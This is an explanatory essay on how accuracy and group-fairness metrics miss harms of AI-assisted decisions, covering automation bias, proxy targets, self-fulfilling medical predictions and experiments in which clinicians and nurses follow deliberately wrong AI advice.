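# Harms of AI-assisted high-stakes decisions that accuracy and bias metrics miss

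## What accuracy and group-fairness metrics measure

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person formally makes after seeing a score, prediction or recommendation from an AI system. Judges make such decisions about bail and sentencing, doctors about treatment, caseworkers about benefits, and recruiters about whom to interview. The decisions are high-stakes when they can seriously affect someone's health, liberty, income, family or work. Organisations that build or buy these systems usually evaluate them by accuracy, which is roughly how often the predictions come true, and by group-fairness metrics, which compare the system's selections or errors across demographic groups. Both measure the software's output. They don't measure what the person does with that output, who is accountable for the result, or how years of use affect a profession or an institution, so a system can do well on all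 the usual metrics while contributing to harm in each of these areas.

### One decision, from data to consequence

A caseworker in a benefits agency has to decide whether to stop a family's payments on suspicion of fraud. The agency has data on the family's income, household size, address and earlier claims. Software from an outside vendor uses these data to estimate the probability that the claim is fraudulent, as a score between 0 and 1. Any claim that scores above a threshold chosen by the agency appears on the caseworker's screen with a flag. She considers the flag together with the file, perhaps telephones the family, and decides. If she stops the payments, the family may miss its rent, and if she was wrong, it may spend months on an appeal.

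Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, writes the general form of this chain in symbols. X is the known characteristics of a person; Y is the true outcome, which nobody knows at the time of the decision; Ŷ = f(X) is the model's prediction; and D is the decision. In the simplest version, which describes a fully automated system, a fixed rule sets D = 1 whenever Ŷ exceeds a threshold τ. The agency employs a caseworker so that D can differ from the flag, and a decision that differs is called an override.

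Evaluators compute the usual metrics after the model scores a claim and before a caseworker handles it. They collect past claims whose true status they know, run the model on them, and compare the prediction Ŷ with the true status Y. This comparison depends on earlier human choices, because the claims whose true status an agency knows are mostly ones that somebody investigated. Baumann raises a similar problem with tools that predict reoffending, where the data will represent a group poorly if judges released few of its members in the past.

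### The metrics, worked through

Suppose the agency tests its tool on 1,000 claims, 500 from each of two demographic groups. In each group, 100 claims are fraudulent (the true cases) and 400 are honest. The tool performs identically on both groups.

| In each group of 500 | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest claims | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 120 | 380 | 500 |

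Accuracy is the share of all claims that the tool classifies correctly, which here is (80 + 360) / 500, or 88%. A tool that never flagged anybody would still score 80%, because four claims in five are honest. Accuracy is therefore worth reading alongside the false positive rate, the share of honest claimants whom the tool flags (40 out of 400, or 10%). The false negative rate is the share of dishonest claims that the tool misses (20 out of 100, or 20%).

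These three numbers change when the agency moves its threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the flag is treated as a score with two values, the AUC in the example is 0.85. In 72% of random pairs of one fraudulent and one honest claim, only the fraudulent claim is flagged (0.8 × 0.9). In another 26% the two claims tie, which adds 0.13.

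A model is calibrated if about 30% of the claims it scores at 0.3 turn out to be fraudulent, and likewise at every other score. A calibrated model can still be useless. One that gave all 1,000 claims a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5. For a yes-or-no flag, the related quantity is the predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, which is 80 out of 120, or 67%.

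Group-fairness metrics compare such numbers between groups. Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, means that the tool flags the same share of each group, and here it flags 24% of both. Equal error rates, or equalized odds, means that the false positive and false negative rates are the same for each group, and here they are 10% and 20% in both. The predictive value is also the same, so the tool treats the groups alike by all of these standards.

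It can do so because the base rate, the share of true cases, is 20% in each group. Equal error rates mean that the tool catches the same share of true cases and wrongly flags the same share of other cases in each group, so a flag is more likely to be correct in a group with a higher base rate. Calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same probability of fraud in every group, so an imperfect tool generally cannot meet both criteria when base rates differ. If the second group had 50 fraudulent claims instead of 100 and the error rates stayed the same, the tool would raise 40 correct flags and 45 false ones there. A flag would be correct 47% of the time in that group and 67% of the time in the other.

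*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a short proof whose conditions concern average scores, not error rates at a cut-off. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its negative cases and y the average score of its positive cases. Calibration means that the scores in the group add up to the expected number of positive cases, so (1 − p)x + py = p. If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the two equations have only one common solution, x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

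The conflict became public through COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Baumann recounts that an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly classified Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and that its high-risk label had similar predictive value across groups at cut-offs of 4 or higher, but that its error rates were unequal across the range of cut-offs. Critics and defenders of the tool could therefore both cite correct figures, and the data cannot settle the moral question of which kind of equality matters more.

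A performance gap between groups does not always mean that a model is badly made. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when populations really differ, for instance because worse living conditions have left one in worse health, even the best possible predictor will usually perform unequally across them. They add that fairness depends on how a policy that uses the model affects people's outcomes, and is not an inherent property of the model.

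### One tool, two caseworkers

The same tool can lead to different amounts of harm depending on how caseworkers use it. Across both groups, the tool raises 240 flags, of which 160 are correct and 80 are false. One caseworker accepts every flag and stops 240 payments, wronging 80 honest claimants. Her colleague checks the files, accepts the 160 correct flags and rejects 60 of the false ones, wronging 20. The first caseworker's final decisions are right in 88% of the 1,000 cases, and her colleague's in 94%. The tool's accuracy, false positive rate, AUC, calibration and group comparisons are the same for both, because evaluators computed them before either caseworker opened a file.

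A tool can also have equal error rates across groups when the decisions made with it do not. For example, a caseworker might give the benefit of the doubt to only one group, rejecting 30 of the tool's 40 false flags in that group and accepting all 40 in the other. The tool's false positive rate would still be 10% in both groups, but the rate for her decisions would be 2.5% in the first group and 10% in the second, a disparity that an audit of the tool alone would miss.

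If the agency sends only flagged files for review, neither the careful caseworker nor the careless one finds the 40 fraudulent claims that the tool didn't flag. Each miss costs the agency money. If a cancer-screening tool produced the same numbers, 40 patients with cancer would not be sent for further tests.

### What the example leaves out

The gap between 80 people wronged and 20 is harm caused by deference, when a person follows advice that she had the means to recognise as wrong. Researchers call this over-reliance, and they call the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, under-reliance. Following a tool is not a fault in itself, because a caseworker whose unaided judgement would be right in 75% of cases does better, on average, by always following a tool that is 88% accurate. The harm comes from the errors she could have caught, so measures of reliance count responses to right and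 wrong advice separately instead of combining them into one rate of agreement with the tool.

Suppose one of the wronged claimants asks for an explanation. The caseworker says the system flagged the claim, the agency says a caseworker made the decision, and the vendor says it supplied only a score. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences, and here nobody fulfils that duty. A count of errors would not record this failure, because the count would be the same in an agency where a named official had to justify each decision and could lose her job over it.

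The remaining kind of harm takes time to appear. The careful colleague may check fewer files in her third year than in her first and lose some of her skill at reading them, which the literature calls deskilling. The agency may set caseloads on the assumption that flagged files take little time to review, or stop training new staff to assess claims without the tool. Metrics computed once on a single test set cannot measure these changes. Baumann writes that most fairness criteria take a static view and "remain agnostic to downstream consequences". He also describes how those consequences can feed back into the data. When a predictive policing system sends more patrols to a neighbourhood, the patrols make more arrests there, and the arrests then seem to justify more patrols, whatever the actual crime rate.

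Computing scholars call it an "abstraction trap" when evaluators assess the model but leave out the people and rules around it. Engineers working on factories and aircraft had met this problem decades earlier.

### Human factors and automation bias

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about control rooms, is one of the best-known texts in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It starts with the designer who regards human operators as unreliable and tries to remove them. Such a designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary set of harder tasks: watching the machine and taking over when it fails. A plant that needs a human to step in is probably behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but automation has taken away the daily practice that would have maintained that skill.

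Bainbridge observed that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so a formerly experienced operator may make the process swing above and below its target, as a beginner would. Rarely used knowledge also becomes slow to recall. Knowledge of the plant's current state takes time to build up, and manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly has none of that knowledge. The first operators of automated plants had once run them by hand and still relied on those skills, which later generations could not be expected to have.

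Her argument about checking applies most directly to scores and recommendations. An organisation installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decision, the operator has no clear basis for rejecting the computer's. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". She was writing about industrial processes, and not all of her argument transfers to casework. She relied on studies showing that people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens, whereas a caseworker reads one file after another and often has information that the model lacks. Her points about lost practice and the missing basis for disagreement apply better to caseworkers.

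In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that the field still uses. Use is an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, commonly after too many false alarms, which often arise because designers ignored the base rate when they set the alarm. The benefits tool correctly leaves 90% of honest claims alone, but one flag in three is still false, and a caseworker who grows tired of false flags may start to dismiss correct ones. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how that affects human performance. This definition gives them part of the responsibility for operators' misuse and disuse.

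Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without adequate checking, even against other evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied it in experiments. *Automation Bias*, which they wrote with colleagues, used the term more narrowly for errors that people make when they treat an automated cue as a substitute for looking for information and thinking it through. Automation bias produces omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong instruction from the machine.

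Professionals can also act on a false alert without checking it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots on a simulated flight received a false message that an engine was on fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. People's reports of their own checking are therefore weak evidence that they check.

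As Aviation Today describes it, the pilots' trial had no comparison group without the aid. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment that had one, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students performed a simplified flight task with 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

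On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), even though the correct reading was in front of them. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. This correlation among 39 people suggests a link between deference and accountability but does not establish one.

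Over all 100 events, the aided students gave 88.67 correct responses and the unaided students 83.68. The published abstract reports that the unaided students out-performed the aided ones, which is true of the events on which the aid was silent but not of the total. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would have recommended the aid, perhaps rightly, but would have missed that it created a kind of error that people without it almost never made.

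In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried to reduce these errors by adding a second crew member, telling some participants that they must verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside the instructions on the screen. None of these measures reliably reduced omission or commission errors. Training that explained both kinds of error lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. When Mosier and colleagues tested pilots, imposing accountability had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern afterwards and had not assigned the feeling, so the pilots' conscientiousness may explain both the feeling and the better performance.

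The concept is now applied well beyond aviation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies it to current AI systems and attributes to it harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. The cockpit experiments alone are not enough to support such broad claims. Most participants were students doing a simplified task, and the experimenters had included a gauge that was always right, so following a wrong instruction was clearly a mistake. A caseworker has no such gauge, her file may be incomplete, a telephone call may mislead her, and the answer arrives months later or not at all. This makes it harder for her to recognise a wrong flag and harder for anyone else to measure how much she relies on it.

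## How a system can pass these metrics and still do harm

Programmers learn early to treat a system as a black box defined by its inputs and outputs. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit of abstraction misleads researchers who try to build fair software. They write that fairness is a property of a court or a workplace, and that the software is only one part of either. They recommend treating the tool, its users, their organisation and its rules as one sociotechnical system, and they name five traps that people can fall into when they draw the boundary more narrowly.

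The framing trap is modelling only part of the system that ought to be fair. A vendor's guarantee that a bail tool will keep racial disparities below a stated level fails if judges follow the tool for some defendants and not for others. The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold, as when one county's courts adopt a bail tool designed around another county's concerns. The formalism trap is mistaking a formula for the whole meaning of a disputed idea. For example, a metric that counts dismissals doesn't show whether an employer fired a worker because of her race, which is illegal, or for a lawful reason.

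The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the habits and values of the people around it. A judge who sees a risk score at sentencing may come to give more weight to locking up dangerous people, although that is only one of at least seven purposes of punishment. The solutionism trap is assuming that the solution to a problem must be technology. A court might buy software to predict who will miss a hearing without first asking whether defendants miss hearings because they are poor.

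Most of this is argument about what could go wrong. Selbst and colleagues write that judges might defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or might resist it because a private company produced it, but they do not measure which happens more often. One piece of evidence for the ripple effect comes from outside AI. The sociologist Steve Barley found that when two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used them in an existing struggle over who could manage the machines and interpret the results.

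Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, criticise the five traps for lacking empirical grounding. Drawing on system safety, an engineering discipline that studies how whole systems fail, they interviewed people who build and oversee models in the financial industry. They found that the usual practices for managing models focus on software, algorithms, inputs and outputs, and neglect the people and institutions around the models. All the organisations whose practices they mapped relied on the same outside company, so the finding may not hold across the industry.

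### Predicting an outcome and improving it

A college or hospital usually wants predictions in order to change an outcome, such as how many students drop out or patients die. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that introducing a model is therefore a change of policy. They want evaluators to examine the final decisions and their outcomes as well as the predictions.

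A standard model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of an outcome for people with characteristics X under the practices in force when the data were collected. Someone deciding whether to act needs the treatment effect, which is the probability of the outcome if they act minus the probability if they do not. Ranking people by the treatment effect can produce a different order than ranking them by the model's estimate.

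Suppose a college can offer tutoring to only one of two students. The first has an 80% chance of dropping out because she plans to move to another city, and tutoring would only reduce that to 78%. The second has a 50% chance because he is failing his courses, and tutoring would reduce that to 25%. A perfectly calibrated dropout model ranks the first student as higher risk. If the college follows the ranking and tutors the first student, it lowers expected dropouts by 0.02, when tutoring the second would have lowered them by 0.25. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar pair of students.

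Sometimes a prediction is all that a decision-maker needs. Kleinberg and others, whose argument Wang and colleagues discuss, give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, and the forecast makes the choice obvious. They think many policy problems are like this, but Wang and colleagues reply that they have not come across one. Ranking people by risk also works when those at highest risk gain most from help. Pfohl and colleagues state this as a condition for relying on accurate risk estimates, and add that there must be no limit on how many people can receive the help. But somebody has to establish that those at highest risk do gain most, which a test of predictive accuracy does not show.

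Past decisions also distort the data. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. Their risk was low because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they received better treatment, so the rating would have been a bad reason to withdraw that care. New decisions can change the outcome being predicted, too. If a court sets higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, the higher bail can make reoffending more likely.

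Results from education are mixed. Liu and colleagues report that a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, while a study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts found weak or no effects. The trial tested the data and the advice together, so it cannot show how much the predictions contributed, and the Wisconsin study was observational. But both studies measured how students fared, which accuracy tests do not.

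### Targets that stand in for something else

Developers can train a model only on recorded data, but organisations often care about things that nobody records. The thing they care about is called the construct, and the recorded substitute is called the target, or proxy. Wang and colleagues list both for eight systems, including these three.

| System | Construct | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
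| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release a defendant, or what bail to set |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or multiple referrals, within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Whether to put a patient in a programme for high-risk cases |

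A proxy does the most damage when its relation to what it stands for differs between groups. Suppose 1,000 people live in each of two neighbourhoods, and 200 in each commit an offence. Police patrol the second neighbourhood more heavily, so they arrest 60 offenders in the first and 120 in the second. A model that predicted every arrest correctly would have 100% accuracy, an AUC of 1 and identical error rates in both places. But it would flag twice as many people in the second, although offending is equally common in both, and it would miss 140 offenders in the first and 80 in the second.

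No test against the arrest records could reveal this, because the same policing produced them. Pfohl and colleagues note more generally that when the outcome measure is biased, evaluators cannot detect the resulting errors in the data unless they already know how the bias works.

Similarly, a model that accurately predicts health care costs can underrate the needs of people with poor access to doctors, because their care may cost less than that of equally ill people with good access. In recruitment, a model may predict how many sales a sales representative will make or whether a flight attendant will stay for a year, but neither target measures whether an employee helps her colleagues.

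Even a diagnosis can be a proxy for the patient's actual condition. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) considers software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow images. The proportion of these cells helps doctors diagnose multiple myeloma, a cancer, but experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells. An accuracy of 94% would mean that the software's output matched the human labels 94% of the time, but how often it was right about the patient would remain uncertain.

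### Predictions that make themselves true

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a model harms patients while its measured performance improves. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre wants to use it less. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now treating the patients who gain least from it. The untreated patients die sooner than before, which makes the model even better at separating longer from shorter survivors.

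In a hypothetical example, a hospital treats 100 patients of type A and 100 of type B. Its model predicts that type A patients will survive and type B patients will die, so doctors stop treating type B.

| | Everyone treated | Only type A treated |
|---|---|---|
| Type A survivors | 80 | 80 |
| Type B survivors | 50 | 20 |
| Deaths | 70 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The AUC here compares each survivor with each patient who died. At first, 80 of the 130 survivors are type A and 50 of the 70 patients who die are type B, so the model ranks 44% of pairs correctly (80/130 × 50/70). Another 45% are ties between patients of the same type, which count as half, so the AUC is about 0.66. After the change, 80 of the 100 survivors are type A and 80 of the 100 patients who die are type B. The model ranks 64% of pairs correctly and 32% tie, so the AUC is 0.80. Thirty more people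 have died, but a monitoring team that looked only at accuracy and AUC would report an improvement.

Reversing the example gives a case in which the AUC falls even though the model helps patients. If a hospital initially treated nobody, then used the model to find and treat type B patients, the AUC would fall from 0.80 to 0.66 while deaths fell from 100 to 70. Managers who saw the lower AUC as a sign of failure might withdraw a model that was saving thirty lives.

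Checking calibration is more likely to reveal the problem. Suppose the model's scores were 0.8 for type A and 0.5 for type B, matching the survival rates when everyone receives treatment. Once doctors stop treating type B, only 20% of patients with a score of 0.5 survive, so the model is no longer calibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they analyse, a calibrated model always loses its calibration if acting on it changes outcomes, so a model that stays calibrated after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes.

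Calibration also fails when a model saves lives, so a hospital that treats every loss of calibration as a fault will mistake its successes for failures. The direction of the error is more useful, because if nothing else has changed, fewer survivors than predicted suggests harm and more suggests benefit. Retraining the model on the new records would remove this evidence. The new model would be calibrated again, but it would give type B a score of 0.2, which would make the case for withholding treatment look stronger than before.

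The proofs cover a simple case in which patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment helps both types of patient and doctors reserve it for those with a good predicted outcome, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. This holds both when doctors previously treated everyone, so some patients lose a treatment that helps them, and when doctors treated no one, so some patients gain it. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases without assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some of them the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

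Doctors sometimes withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly. Prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, for example, are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is unlikely to help. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients below that threshold, none of them receives ECMO, so nobody notices when the technology has improved enough to make it worth trying for them.

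Acting on a prediction can also keep doctors from finding out whether it was right, even when it doesn't change the outcome. If they withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, her death seems to confirm the prediction, but so would the death of a patient whom treatment could have saved. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) treats this as the core problem, because it prevents doctors from learning from what happens. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests a partial remedy: giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

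### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. The term covers pretrial risk scores but not software that applies a fixed eligibility rule for welfare, which involves no machine learning. Developers promise that predictive optimization will be accurate, fair and efficient, but Wang and colleagues argue that it fails by those standards. They conclude that developers and the organisations that deploy these systems should have to justify them in advance, so that critics no longer have to prove harm afterwards.

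Wang and colleagues' argument consists of seven objections, which they tested on eight systems chosen from 47 possible examples. Two of the objections are that good predictions may not lead to good decisions and that targets often differ from what people care about. More accurate prediction would not resolve either objection. A more accurate model of arrests still has arrests as its target, and a more accurate dropout model still does not identify the students whom tutoring would help. Developers would have to change the task by choosing a better target or estimating treatment effects. Wang and colleagues accept that causal methods can help, but these methods may need data specific to each setting and years of waiting for outcomes, in which case customers could no longer use the system immediately.

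A third objection is that training data seldom match the place where an organisation uses the model. Better engineering helps more with this problem. The Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the tool's thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. Local data and new thresholds could correct this, but they could not show outcomes that nobody observed, such as whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid.

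Some outcomes are also hard to predict with any model. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a model with two inputs predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Extra data may add little when a crime is a spur-of-the-moment act. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening condition, from the health software company Epic. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but a 2021 study found 0.63. According to Liu and colleagues, the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. These results are poor, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a model's AUC can also fall in use because doctors act on its warnings and prevent the outcome.

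Unequal performance between groups is partly an accuracy problem, because the conflict between equal error rates and calibration shrinks as predictions improve. But better predictions do not change why base rates differ. Wang and colleagues regard statistical fairness criteria as tools for detecting symptoms of injustice, and they think the best remedy may lie outside the software, such as helping defendants get to court.

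People need a way to contest a decision even when the system is accurate. To do that, they need to see the data about them and understand how the model used it, and someone needs time to review their appeals. Wang and colleagues report that incorrect criminal histories have produced incorrect COMPAS scores, and that defendants cannot change or challenge the information the tool uses. It is also harder to say who is responsible for an error when nobody can trace it. Simpler models would be easier to explain, often with little loss of accuracy, but hearing appeals properly would still reduce the savings that developers promise.

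People change their behaviour when a score matters to them. Job applicants fill their résumés with keywords from the advertisement. A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients expected to live longer after a transplant. It was rejected partly because people whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, which would have given patients less reason to look after their kidneys. Developers can avoid inputs that are easy to manipulate, but accuracy on old data does not show how people will behave once they know the rule.

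The argument is strong as a list of questions for anyone who buys or builds such a system, but less secure as a verdict on the whole class. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in every system, but much of it is partial or circumstantial, including all seven entries for the life insurance tool Velogica. They attribute this largely to a lack of transparency and published research. They also say that their analysis applies less strongly to systems further from their definition, and the boundary can blur when a person weighs the score alongside other factors, as in many AI-assisted decisions. They concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would either leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harms.

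### What the metrics are still good for

The alternatives to prediction also have faults. Human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and there is some evidence from courts that judges who override an algorithm do worse than the algorithm would have. Written rules can be crude, and officials seldom test whether the rules work. A model with serious flaws may still be better than a bad rule, so Liu and colleagues recommend comparing a model with the "bureaucratic counterfactual", meaning whatever the organisation would do without it.

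Metrics also let outsiders check a developer's claims. Independent researchers could contradict Epic's figure because they used the same measure as the company, and ProPublica could show that COMPAS had unequal error rates because it could compare the tool's scores with later records. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that formal prediction makes discrimination more apparent. A caseworker's hunches are much harder to audit, since they may leave no record.

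Several remedies that critics propose involve measuring more. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give randomly selected caregivers access to a model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Such a trial could have revealed the extra deaths in the invented hospital. Gitau wants developers to publish how often experts disagreed about the labels. Selbst and colleagues say designers can avoid the formalism trap without rejecting mathematics, and they suggest including at least one social element, such as an institution or a possible human action, in the analysis. But measurement will not settle everything, because a defendant's claim to have a wrong record corrected does not depend on how common wrong records are, and people cannot use a metric to decide which purpose of punishment should come first.

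Theory can show that these harms are possible, but not how often they happen. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can keep a good AUC while making patients worse off, but they used simulated data, not patient records. Wang and colleagues drew their eight systems from a pool that came partly from newspaper articles, and chose them because the tools were widespread and the decisions important, so their findings don't show how common the flaws are in systems in general. The harm also depends on how often people follow the advice. If doctors in the invented hospital had overruled the model for a random half of the type B patients, the expected number of extra deaths would have been fifteen instead of thirty.

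## Experiments on whether people follow wrong advice

It is hard to observe how often people act on a tool's mistakes in ordinary work, because nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong. Experimenters therefore assemble a set of patients or job applicants, establish the correct answers, and choose which advice will be wrong. They then compare how people decide when the advice is right, wrong or missing.

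Researchers can test whether people follow wrong AI advice by simulating the AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of this kind, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

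### Doctors with access to ChatGPT

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, give advice in fluent, confident prose. This could make their errors more persuasive than errors presented as a bare number. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this concern as plausible but not directly tested in the studies it reviewed.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The trial's protocol and analysis plan, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), dates from about three weeks before the trial began, so the researchers had less room to choose an analysis afterwards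 that made the results look better.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are short written patient cases. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to a control group, which could read ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Doctors in both groups could also use conventional diagnostic resources, and nobody had to open the recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Three doctors who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence cited for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

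The control group scored 84.9% on average, and the group given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the control group and 76.1% in the group given flawed advice, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six vignettes, including the three where both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors had no effect on those three, the loss on the three with flawed advice was about twice as large, or 28 points. The averages also include doctors who never looked at the recommendations and so could not have been misled by them, which lowers the measured effect further.

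However, the trial had no group working without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. For example, a doctor might score 75% on her own, 85% with good advice throughout, and 73% when half the advice is wrong. Her score with the flawed advice would be 12 points lower than with the good advice, but only two points lower than on her own. The mammogram figures leave the same uncertainty because they also compare right suggestions with wrong ones. Testing whether bad advice is worse than no advice requires a group that gets none.

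### When bad advice is worse than none

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, included such a condition in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the design. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, they also saw a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations marking the relevant data, both, or neither. The AI was a custom-built early-warning tool, similar to ones already used in health care.

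Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

The measure can fall by more than 100% because it is based on the gap between participants' ratings of emergency patients and their ratings of other patients. Suppose that without AI they rated emergency patients at 7 and the others at 4, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points, while a 100% deterioration would close it, so that the ratings no longer distinguished the two kinds of patient. A 120% deterioration would reverse the gap, meaning participants would be slightly more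 worried about the patients who were in no danger.

The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants found easy on their own. Participants who saw a misleading prediction got these easy cases wrong, although a nurse could in principle have caught the algorithm's mistakes on them. This was over-reliance, because participants could avoid these errors without the algorithm's advice.

Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right or wrong, and that seeing it changed how they read the rest of the chart. If so, telling people to try harder would not help much. Morey and colleagues don't think the participants were lazy or had knowingly handed the decision to the machine, but this is an interpretation based on ratings, not a direct record of what participants were thinking.

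### Joint activity testing

The study is also an example of joint activity testing, a method that the Ohio State laboratory has developed since 2020 for evaluating people and automation together. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo say the method aims to measure how combined performance changes as the work gets harder.

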